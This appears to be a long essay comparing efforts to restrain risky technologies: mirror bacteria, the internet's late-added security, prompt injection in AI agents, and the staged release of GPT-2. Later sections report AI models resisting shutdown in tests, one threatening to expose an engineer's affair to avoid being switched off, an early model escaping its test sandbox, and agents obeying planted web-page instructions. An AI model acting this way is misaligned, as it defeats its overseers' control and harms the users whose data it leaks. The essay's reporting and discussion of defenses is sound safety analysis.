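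Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in July that Adamala's own laboratory had made simple synthetic cells, of ordinary handedness, that feed, grow and reproduce. This is the kind of research the 2024 authors had wanted to protect. But learning to build ordinary cells better may also make mirror cells easier to build, so they could arrive sooner than the estimated minimum of ten years.

Some scientists disagree with the warning. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food and face fierce competition from natural organisms. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who served on a US biotechnology commission,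 thinks mirror life distracts from existing dangers.

Perrin's objection is a good reason to do more experiments. An immune system's strong response to some mirror molecules does not show that it would stop a living mirror bacterium, but the case for the danger also relies heavily on inference. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to harmless mirror molecules without making a mirror organism. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants said that evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and one thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk.

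Uncertainty matters less if people give up little by holding back. Suppose a ban works, and a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as losing the benefits of mirror bacteria. The ban is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01 percent. If a broader ban also blocks useful medicines, and the lost benefits are 100 times as large, the chance must be above 1 percent. Doubts like Ellington's therefore barely weaken the case against making mirror bacteria, but they matter a great deal when deciding what else to ban.

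The main argument is over mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider a mirror version a red line. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to make one because it could help produce drugs. He argues that a large gap remains between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, wants the line drawn well before the final step, so that someone who goes slightly too far does not cause a disaster.

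### Why mirror life is easier to give up

Agreement on mirror life has been unusually easy so far. The two cases differ in several ways that help to explain it:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Mirror life, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the technology | Already working and easy to use | Probably at least ten years away |
| Laboratories | A growing number | Few, with little funding |
| Commercial interest | A pending patent and likely new drugs | Little interest in the organism itself |
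| What scientists gave up | Certain experiments for about seven months | The goal, unless new evidence shows it is safe |
| Main response | Containment | Not creating the organism |

The lack of money at stake may matter most. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, doubled in value when its shares went on sale in 1980. Fewer people stand to lose from restrictions before such an industry exists. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to have few benefits. A drug company that wanted mirror molecules could probably make them without mirror bacteria.

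Agreement is also easier when research has a clear stopping point. People may disagree about mirror ribosomes but still agree not to make a living mirror organism. In 1975, the same method could produce insulin or a dangerous bacterium, so scientists had no comparable stopping point and had to judge many kinds of experiment separately.

Voluntary restraint may still fail. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that funders and publishers should enforce the rules because researchers depend on both. Breit had used the journals in a similar way in 1940. Lentzos also recalled that many papers appeared as soon as NIH ended a three-year halt to certain virus experiments in 2017, which suggested to her that work had continued during the halt. Funders and journals have even less power over a secret government program. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*,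 in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a proposal for regular decision points in research gives too little attention to people who want to cause harm.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that someone might wrongly think mirror life could be a controllable weapon. They recommend that the United States work with China, avoid secrecy and commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects another country is doing so. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not persuade the Soviets to do the same, so this promise might not stop a rival either. But a second mirror organism would not protect anyone from the first, so a country that suspects a rival has nothing to gain by racing.

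## The internet and AI agents: security added after the design

The biologists at Asilomar made rules for accidents and left deliberate attackers for later. In the 1970s and 1980s, the internet's designers similarly prepared for equipment that breaks but hardly at all for people who lie. Engineers added most of the internet's security after the basic design was in wide use. Developers of AI agents, language models that can take actions such as browsing the web or sending email, now have a related problem because an agent can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text that somebody else has planted for it to read.

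### What the designers wanted

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), started in 1969 so that the computer scientists it funded could use one another's machines. In 1983 the network switched to TCP/IP, the rules that computers still follow to exchange data in small packets. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had helped lead the development of those rules, explained the reasoning behind them in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988).

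The overall aim was to connect existing networks, and Clark listed seven further goals in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when networks or gateways, now called routers, were lost. The next five were support for several types of service, support for many kinds of network, shared management, low cost and easy connection of new computers. Tracking who used what came last, because an army at war cares more about staying connected than about billing. Clark wrote that a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

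The list doesn't mention security. In a 2013 commentary, Clark found this odd and noted that his original text did not hint that somebody might cause failures on purpose. When he drew up requirements for a future internet around 2008, he put security first.

The first goal also made misbehavior harder to control. The designers stored the record of each conversation in the computers at either end, so that if a gateway failed, the packets could take another path and the two computers could continue where they left off. But a gateway that keeps no record of a conversation can't check whether the computers are behaving properly. Clark acknowledged in 2013 that the design depended on trusting those computers and included no way of dealing with ones that misbehaved.

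That trust was reasonable in 1973, when the ARPANET had only 37 nodes. Alex McKenzie worked at BBN, the company that built the first routers. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), he recalled that his team thought they were building a prototype, and that someone would later learn from their mistakes and build a better network. His colleague David Walden told Xconomy that "somebody would have been fired" if anyone at one of the sites had misbehaved.

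Even trusted users could do a lot of damage. Steve Crocker, who led the students who wrote the ARPANET's first protocols, described one case in ICANN's *A Conversation with Steve Crocker and Leonard Kleinrock* (2014). In the early 1970s he advised some Air Force programmers to speed up their transfers by sending many messages at once. Four seconds after they started their program, the entire ARPANET stopped, and BBN had to phone the sites one by one to get the routers restarted. The puzzled programmers tried again, with the same result. Anyone could have done the same thing deliberately, but the engineers had no reason to expect that someone would.

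### What stood in the way

A few people did raise security early. At a seminar in Colorado in January 1972, the computer scientist Peter Denning wanted the network to identify whoever was trying to log in to his machines, much as caller ID does on a telephone. Xconomy reports that most participants opposed this, and that the idea of a right to anonymity won. Denning thinks caller ID would have prevented many later attacks. He is probably too optimistic, because attackers often work through computers they have already broken into, and caller ID would then identify an innocent owner.

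Meanwhile, the Defense Department was building encryption for its own use. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that design work started in 1973 and the system was running by 1976. In *Computer Security, Part 2*, Yost describes DuPont and Fidler's research on one such device, the Private Line Interface, which BBN built for the ARPANET. The device sat between a computer and the network's switches, so the network did not have to change. The military moved its machines to a separate network in 1983. Fidler says many people were working on security, but not for the civilian internet.

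Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, also worked on a secure network for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in the mid-1970s. According to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, that network's encryption tools might have protected the internet too, but they were classified and Cerf could not share them with his colleagues.

Researchers outside government were then inventing public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. They described the idea publicly in 1976 and the first practical method, RSA, in 1977. Cerf told the South China Morning Post, in *The internet was born with two major flaws*, that he had already spent five years on the protocols and wanted to see whether they worked. Adding the new method would have delayed him. According to Cloudmark's *"Father of the Internet" wasn't thinking about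 attacks*, he had also assumed that a Defense Department network would run only over encrypted links, and by the time the standard took shape around 1978 he thought it was too late to add encryption.

The switch to TCP/IP was still about five years away, so "too late" partly reflects Cerf's hurry. But computers were slow, and public-key encryption needs a lot of calculation. The designers were already limiting computation on much simpler tasks. Clark recalls that they rejected variable-length addresses, which would have left more room for growth, because routers would have had trouble reading them at 1.5 megabits per second.

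The government also discouraged civilian work on encryption. The NSA regarded one of the new techniques as classified even though its inventors had used no secret material. In July 1977 the engineering society that had published their papers received a letter warning that federal arms export rules covered encryption. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000, and for years American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with keys only 40 bits long. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student took eight days to find one by trying possible values on idle computers.

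Cerf has given different answers about what he would change. In Slashdot's *What Vint Cerf Would Do Differently*, he said he would have liked to include public-key encryption if it had been feasible. He told the South China Morning Post that even in hindsight he doubted it would have been a good idea, because many early users were students who might have lost their keys and locked themselves out. These answers are compatible if he wanted the protection but doubted that people would have tolerated it.

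### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, a few months after Clark's paper appeared, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It exploited weak passwords and faults in common software. Morris apparently did not intend to do damage, but the worm kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected until they were too busy to do anything else. The usual estimate, which was little more than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

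The worm exploited faults in the computers at the ends of the network, so better encryption would not have stopped it. The design relied on those computers to behave correctly, and the network had no way to restrain them.

Engineers disagreed about how much the worm mattered. Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory at UCLA was the ARPANET's first site, told the ICANN audience that people had behaved well for 20 years, so he and his colleagues dismissed the worm as an aberration. He now calls that a "big mistake." But DARPA set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks. About a year later, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, created a security division. Crocker became its head. In a mailing-list discussion reproduced in Denny's *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026), he recalled suggesting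 that every standard be required to include a section on security.

Authors could meet the requirement without doing any work, often by writing only that their memo did not discuss security. Brian Carpenter, a network engineer formerly at the physics laboratory CERN, said in the same discussion that most of these sections were very weak for many years. Greg Skinner, another participant in Denny's thread, thought the worm had made engineers more aware of security. Both can be right, since engineers could be more aware of security and still not know how to protect a system that thousands of organizations already used.

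### Routes announced on trust

Routing illustrates how expensive the delay became. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which find paths to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Two engineers, Kirk Lougheed and Yakov Rekhter, sketched it on napkins in January 1989. In outline, it works like this:

1. A network announces to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to.
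2. Each neighbor adds its own number to the announcement and passes it on, until networks all over the world have received it.
3. A router sends data according to the announcement for the smallest block that contains the destination. If several announcements cover the same block, it usually prefers the shortest path.

BGP does not require a network to prove that it holds the addresses it announces. On February 24, 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a route for 256 of YouTube's addresses so that it could discard the traffic, and by mistake the announcement reached a large provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on to the rest of the world. YouTube's own announcement covered 1,024 addresses, including those 256. Routers preferred the route for the smaller block, so much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours.

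That was an accident, but thieves can exploit the same gap. In April 2018 somebody used false routes to send a cryptocurrency website's visitors to a fake copy and stole about $150,000.

In April 1989, two months before the first BGP specification came out, Steven Bellovin of Bell Labs published a paper warning that attackers could divert traffic with false routing information. Clark had written in 1988 that gateways run by different organizations exchanged routes without completely trusting each other. He also complained that operators had to set many routing rules by hand, which led to errors. Rekhter told *The Washington Post* in 2015 that the early priority was to get things working and that nobody thought people would use the protocol maliciously, but the second claim can't be true of the whole field.

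The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records. The registries that hand out internet addresses began offering it widely in 2011, 22 years after BGP. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record stating which network may announce it and how small the announced blocks may be. Other networks download these records and reject announcements that conflict with them. If YouTube had signed such a record and the Hong Kong provider had checked it, the provider would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's route.

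Adoption was slowed because a signed record only helps when other networks check it, so the first networks to sign or check gained little. If 10 percent of routes have records and 10 percent of networks check them, a false announcement fails in roughly 1 percent of cases. At 50 percent each, it fails in 25 percent. In practice, a few large carriers pass on much of the world's routing information, so their checks also protect many smaller networks. Doug Madory and Job Snijders, two routing specialists, found in 2022 that checking reduced the spread of invalid routes by between half and two thirds.

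In May 2024, signed records covered just over half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still widely used address system, according to monitoring by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That was 13 years after the launch of RPKI and 35 years after the first version of BGP. The records can be used to check where a route starts, but not whether the rest of the announced path is genuine. The IETF published a standard for signing whole paths in 2017, but hardly anyone uses it.

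Cerf told the South China Morning Post that security "is retrofittable into the internet." He is right about web pages, which a site and a browser can encrypt without anyone else's cooperation. Netscape introduced web encryption in the mid-1990s, but encrypted pages did not make up half of those loaded in the Firefox browser until early 2017. Routing is harder to fix because a network's safety depends on what thousands of other networks do.

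### Would a secure internet have spread?

Cerf's main defense of the original design is that difficult security might have kept the network from attracting enough users to survive. Openness did help the internet grow. In an interview with Xconomy, the historian Janet Abbate contrasts the internet, where people could connect whatever they liked, with AT&T's telephone system. AT&T controlled its network so tightly that it fought sales of the Hush-A-Phone, an attachment that made calls more private. Crocker's group also deliberately kept its protocols thin so that others could add to them or replace them.

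The argument is weaker for the ARPANET's first years. Kleinrock recalled at the ICANN event that almost every researcher refused to join at first, because they didn't want strangers using up their computers' time. ARPA replied that they had to join because it was paying for their work. Since ARPA could require researchers to join, it could also have required some security. It had less power later, as universities and companies outside the Defense Department connected by choice.

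As a compromise, Kleinrock suggested that the designers should have built in strong checks on users and files, switched them off immediately so that anyone could join easily, and then turned them up slowly as problems appeared. His plan avoids Cerf's objection about students and their keys. It also resembles Collingridge's recommendation, because it keeps an option open while that is still easy to do.

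The designers would still have had to guess which security methods would last. In 1977 the US government adopted an encryption standard with 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found such a key in under three days. If the internet had depended on that standard permanently, its users would have had a false sense of security. Kleinrock's plan would have worked only if engineers could also replace the methods. Allowing for this would have been much easier than achieving perfect security, and would probably not have deterred many users.

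### One channel for instructions and data

Language models have a comparable weakness. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page or email it reads as one sequence of text. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give the rules and the request priority, but this training creates only a strong tendency. If a web page contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A chatbot that only talks may give a silly answer as a result, but an agent with access to someone's email might forward private messages to a stranger.

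Developers knew about prompt injection before they gave models much power to act, and they went ahead without a cure. Preamble, a security company, reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly, and the programmer Simon Willison named it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers could hide instructions in material that a model would later retrieve. A month later OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services.

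There is still no agreement on whether prompt injection can be fully prevented. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared it with an older attack on databases, in which a program runs text typed by a visitor as a command. Programmers can prevent the database attack by sending commands and data separately. The NCSC argued that language models have no such separation, so prompt injection may never be eliminated. It said organizations should limit the damage a successful attack can do. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

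Developers have made attacks harder. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeded about 1 percent of the time in a web browsing test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. A 1 percent failure rate that might be tolerable for a random fault in some products is more serious here because an attacker can target many people. If a million agents read a hostile page and 1 percent follow its instructions, 10,000 users are harmed.

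Tests can also overstate how well a defense works. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of the defenses, the original tests had found attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

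A more promising approach is to assume the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict the system around it. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere built a system called CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't take any action. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system, and its design guarantees protection against certain kinds of attack. The NCSC was pessimistic about the model itself, so its view is consistent with this result. Such restrictions also help when nobody is attacking. In 2026 several agents entered outside companies' systems during tests, even though nobody had planted instructions for them.

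Cerf's argument about adoption applies here too, because people want agents that can read anything and act on it. But the loss in CaMeL's test was only seven percentage points, and an AI company, unlike the internet's engineers, can change its own agent for every user at once without waiting for thousands of other organizations to agree. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, meant for people at high risk of attack. Among other limits, it replaces live web browsing with stored copies of pages. Most users don't have it switched on, so they keep the convenience of the features it restricts but remain exposed to the risks.

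## AI researchers' late attention to safety and the staged release of GPT-2

AI developers had known about prompt injection for less than a year when they connected chatbots to outside services, but they had known for decades that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Turing described that danger in 1951, yet most leading researchers gave it little attention until 2023. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps over nine months as a precaution against a different danger, deliberate misuse.

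### Warnings from 1951 to 2019

Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from the year of that prediction, in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments." He thought people would feel humbled even if this worked.

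Two other mathematicians explained how control might be lost. I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, pointed out in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one. He thought the resulting "explosion" could lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. A year later, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that learning machines might develop strategies faster than their programmers could follow. He imagined a machine trained on a war game that might sacrifice the nation to win on points, because the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

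In 1965 Good wrote a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Although Good saw the danger, the paper's opening sentence says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the line about the last invention often leave that sentence out.

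Later warnings were more specific. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by 26 researchers, predicted AI-assisted hacking, drone attacks and propaganda, and asked scientists to consider misuse before publishing. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed keeping machines under human control by making them uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

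Anyone in the field could therefore have known by 1960 that controlling intelligent machines would be a problem, but not when such machines would arrive or how they would work.

### Bengio's reasons for waiting

Yoshua Bengio started his research career in 1986 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. He had read a draft of Russell's book and understood its argument, but it did not change what he worked on. He tried to explain why in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

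Bengio's first reason for not turning to safety sooner was that he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that society would enjoy many benefits from AI well before then. This view was common, but it is a weak reason to wait, because if the safety work also takes decades, the short end of that range leaves little time to spare. Bengio compares the disagreement among AI researchers to the one between Fermi and Szilard over what caution required in 1939.

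The second reason was that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He was right about those systems, but he could infer little about their successors from their incompetence.

Bengio also expected human-level AI to work differently from current methods, so designing protections in advance seemed difficult. This was his most reasonable argument, but it proved partly wrong. His own group had worked on attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and attention became the basis of the language models that later alarmed him. He could have studied its safety without knowing how important it would become.

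The last reason was that researchers want to believe their work does good. Bengio found it painful to consider that his might be destructive. He felt good about his research while "somehow looking the other way" on the risk of catastrophe. In a later interview, quoted in Turner's *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don't regulate AI*, he said that it is difficult "to go against your own church."

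It is hard to tell how much this last reason mattered. Bengio changed his mind within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when he saw that it had largely mastered language. He then cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. That new evidence about timing alone could explain the change. LeCun had as much of his career at stake as Bengio and Hinton but came to the opposite conclusion, so self-image can't fully explain who changed sides.

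Bengio helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 and supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But he writes that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous, or whether some code should be kept from the public. AI researchers were not trained to ask this, although Szilard had raised the question about physics in 1935 and biologists had stopped work over a similar one in 1974.

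### Hinton's change of mind and LeCun's objections

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He left Google that May. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as consoling himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He later said he had always planned to retire at 75, but timed the announcement so that he could speak freely.

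One of Hinton's arguments was that computers share knowledge much faster than people do. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to Bengio's account. At that rate, it would take 13 years to read out a network with a billion 16-bit parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Identical copies of a network can exchange their parameters in seconds, so thousands of copies can learn different things and pool the results. Hinton concluded that AI built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it.

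In 2025 Hinton told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that ten years earlier he would have put systems like today's chatbots 30 years away. He compared prediction to driving in fog. If 100 yards of fog block 99 percent of a car's light, 200 yards block 99.99 percent, so a driver who sees well at one distance may see nothing at twice that distance. He thinks the next year or two are fairly clear, but ten years is much too far ahead to predict. By the same reasoning, AI could also arrive later than he fears.

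Hinton no longer believes an off switch would work, because an AI much smarter than its operator could talk the operator out of using it. He wants developers to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares for her baby, but he hasn't explained how to do so. Bengio took another approach and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop AI that makes predictions and gives explanations without pursuing goals of its own.

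LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought both of them were wrong. He argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, so they will not lead to human-level intelligence. Hinton told Zhao that he partly agreed. He said that a system learns much more efficiently from video and from handling objects, but can still learn a surprising amount about the world from text alone.

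In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun also argued that evolution gave animals their drive to survive and dominate, and that machines will not have it unless people build it in. Bostrom and Hinton reply that a machine could try to survive without such a drive, because staying switched on helps it reach almost any goal. Experiments have given this reply some support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, described tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which AI models resisted being shut down. Hinton cites a test in which a model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after learning that he might turn it off. The testers set up these situations deliberately, and the models may have been imitating stories about rebellious machines, so the tests show that the behavior occurs but are weaker evidence about why.

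Others object to the idea of a machine takeover altogether. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, called it senseless to speak of one machine that does everything, and said software can't threaten humanity without weapons, energy and physical equipment. His first objection looks weak now that a single model can write programs, prove theorems and control robots. The second is stronger, though a system that can persuade or pay people might not need physical equipment of its own.

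### How OpenAI released GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first released only a much smaller one.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave misuse as the reason for the staged release of GPT-2. The company worried that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam. It didn't suggest that GPT-2 might escape human control, the danger Hinton later wished he had considered sooner. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the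 field time to discuss what to publish.

In May OpenAI adopted staged release, in which it published larger versions one at a time and looked for harm after each. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions:

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
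| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The final version of GPT-2 was twice the size of the previous one but scored only 0.19 points higher on credibility, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. The best argument for releasing a model in stages is that the developer can measure how much more convincing each version is before deciding on the next. However, OpenAI already had all four versions and could have compared them privately. Publishing the smaller versions also let it see how other people used them.

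### What the monitoring found

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A capable government agency, for example, was unlikely to announce its plans on a public forum.

The company's partners found reasons for concern. In a Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 stories. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

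OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, but said this was not good enough to use alone. Suppose a website receives 100,000 articles, 1,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector also mislabels 5 percent of human writing. It would correctly flag 950 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 4,950 human-written ones. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9 percent accuracy. At that rate, the detector would correctly flag 999 articles and wrongly flag 99.

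The absence of misuse doesn't prove that the staged release prevented any. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. OpenAI had expected misuse too early, the opposite of Hinton's mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. Criminals needed tools as easy to use as ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI had imagined an attacker with skills like its own. OpenAI also hadn't predicted what Clark considered the most disruptive use so far, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

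### Replication and the charge of hype

In August 2019, six months after the announcement, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling published their own version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing, which Google had donated, would cost about $50,000. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

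Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had also trained a model of the same size and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers. His model was much worse than he had thought. *Addendum* reports that it scored 109 on a test of word prediction where GPT-2 scored 8.6 (lower is better). Copying the published design was not enough to match GPT-2's performance, and some attempts took longer than the Brown students' success would suggest.

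Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. Journalists had received information early on condition that they all wait until the same day to publish, but one language researcher complained that nobody he knew in the field had seen the large model. According to The Next Web, LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark later agreed in part, writing that OpenAI had studied synthetic news but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

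People who worked on AI policy viewed the staged release more favorably. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that they welcomed the effort to develop publication norms even though this model was not especially risky. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, similarly thought that staging had achieved little because the work was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

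Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 mainly slowed research on countermeasures, because such models were the best tools for identifying their own text. OpenAI's detector weakens this argument, because the company built it from a different, much smaller model and trained it on samples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had published similar samples in May, so researchers could study detection without the full model.

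Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 also backfired, because it encouraged others to build similar systems to prove OpenAI wrong. This may be true of Leahy and the Brown students, but it is less convincing for large companies, which had their own reasons to build language models. Nvidia trained one more than five times the size of GPT-2 that August. Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes cheap so quickly.

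Staged release delayed public access to a model the size of the full GPT-2 by at most about six months. OpenAI and its partners used the time for some useful studies, and the delay did little harm to other researchers. The extra time would have been more valuable if anyone had known how to fix the problems they found.

### Later publishing habits

Few companies continued to release models in order of size. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry instead tested models, trained them to refuse harmful requests and then released them. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next model, only through an online service, so it could monitor customers and cut off those who misused it. Other developers kept publishing their models for anyone to download, which can't be undone. In 2022 Stability AI tried a compromise by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion online first, but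 somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

A developer that grants early access can punish critics by withdrawing it. To prevent this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board choose who gets to test a model during a staged release.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, it was the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public. The evidence of danger was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2 in 2019. In one test, Mythos Preview built working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, compared with twice for its predecessor. Britain's AI Security Institute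 found that Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, though against weak defenses.

In June Anthropic released a version to the public with limits on what users could do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this the same publicity routine as in 2019. But the selected organizations could use the two months to repair flaws in their software before attackers had the same tool. In 2019 there was nothing comparable to repair, because a software patch can't stop readers from believing false stories.

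### Would an earlier start have helped?

In 2023 LeCun compared demands for safe superintelligence to asking someone in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, before anyone had built one. If he is right, Hinton and Bengio lost little by waiting to work on safety. One way to test this is to check how much of the safety work done before 2015 was still in use in 2026.

| Idea from before 2015 | What had become of it by 2026 |
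|---|---|
| A machine may pursue the goal people wrote down instead of the one they meant | A common fault that developers look for in training and tests |
| A machine may resist shutdown in order to reach its goal | Testers have produced this behavior in language models |
| Confine a dangerous AI to a sealed computer system | Standard practice, though models sometimes get out |
| Let machines learn what people want from examples of human choices | Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers |
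| Prove mathematically that a program will keep its goals when it rewrites its own code | Little use, because nobody writes a language model's goals as code |
| Write down an ideal goal for a single all-powerful AI | No leading developer works this way |

The first four ideas don't depend much on how a machine works, so they still applied to language models. The last two came largely from MIRI and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and relied on AI having an explicit goal that programmers could inspect, a kind of AI that never arrived. So LeCun's comparison holds for detailed engineering but not for identifying the problems. An engineer in 1930 couldn't have tested a jet's turbine blades, but could have predicted that an engine failure in flight would be dangerous.

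However, identifying a problem early did not solve it. According to The Decoder, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from the sealed system where Anthropic was testing it, decades after people first discussed that risk. MIRI started in 2000 but still has no method it trusts, and Clark reported that it now wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. But only a small group worked on the problem for most of that time, so MIRI's experience is poor evidence about what hundreds of leading researchers could have done.

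Early warnings also attracted people to the technology. In early 2015 Sam Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and that December he helped found OpenAI. Szilard had similarly wanted money to search for the chain reaction he feared.

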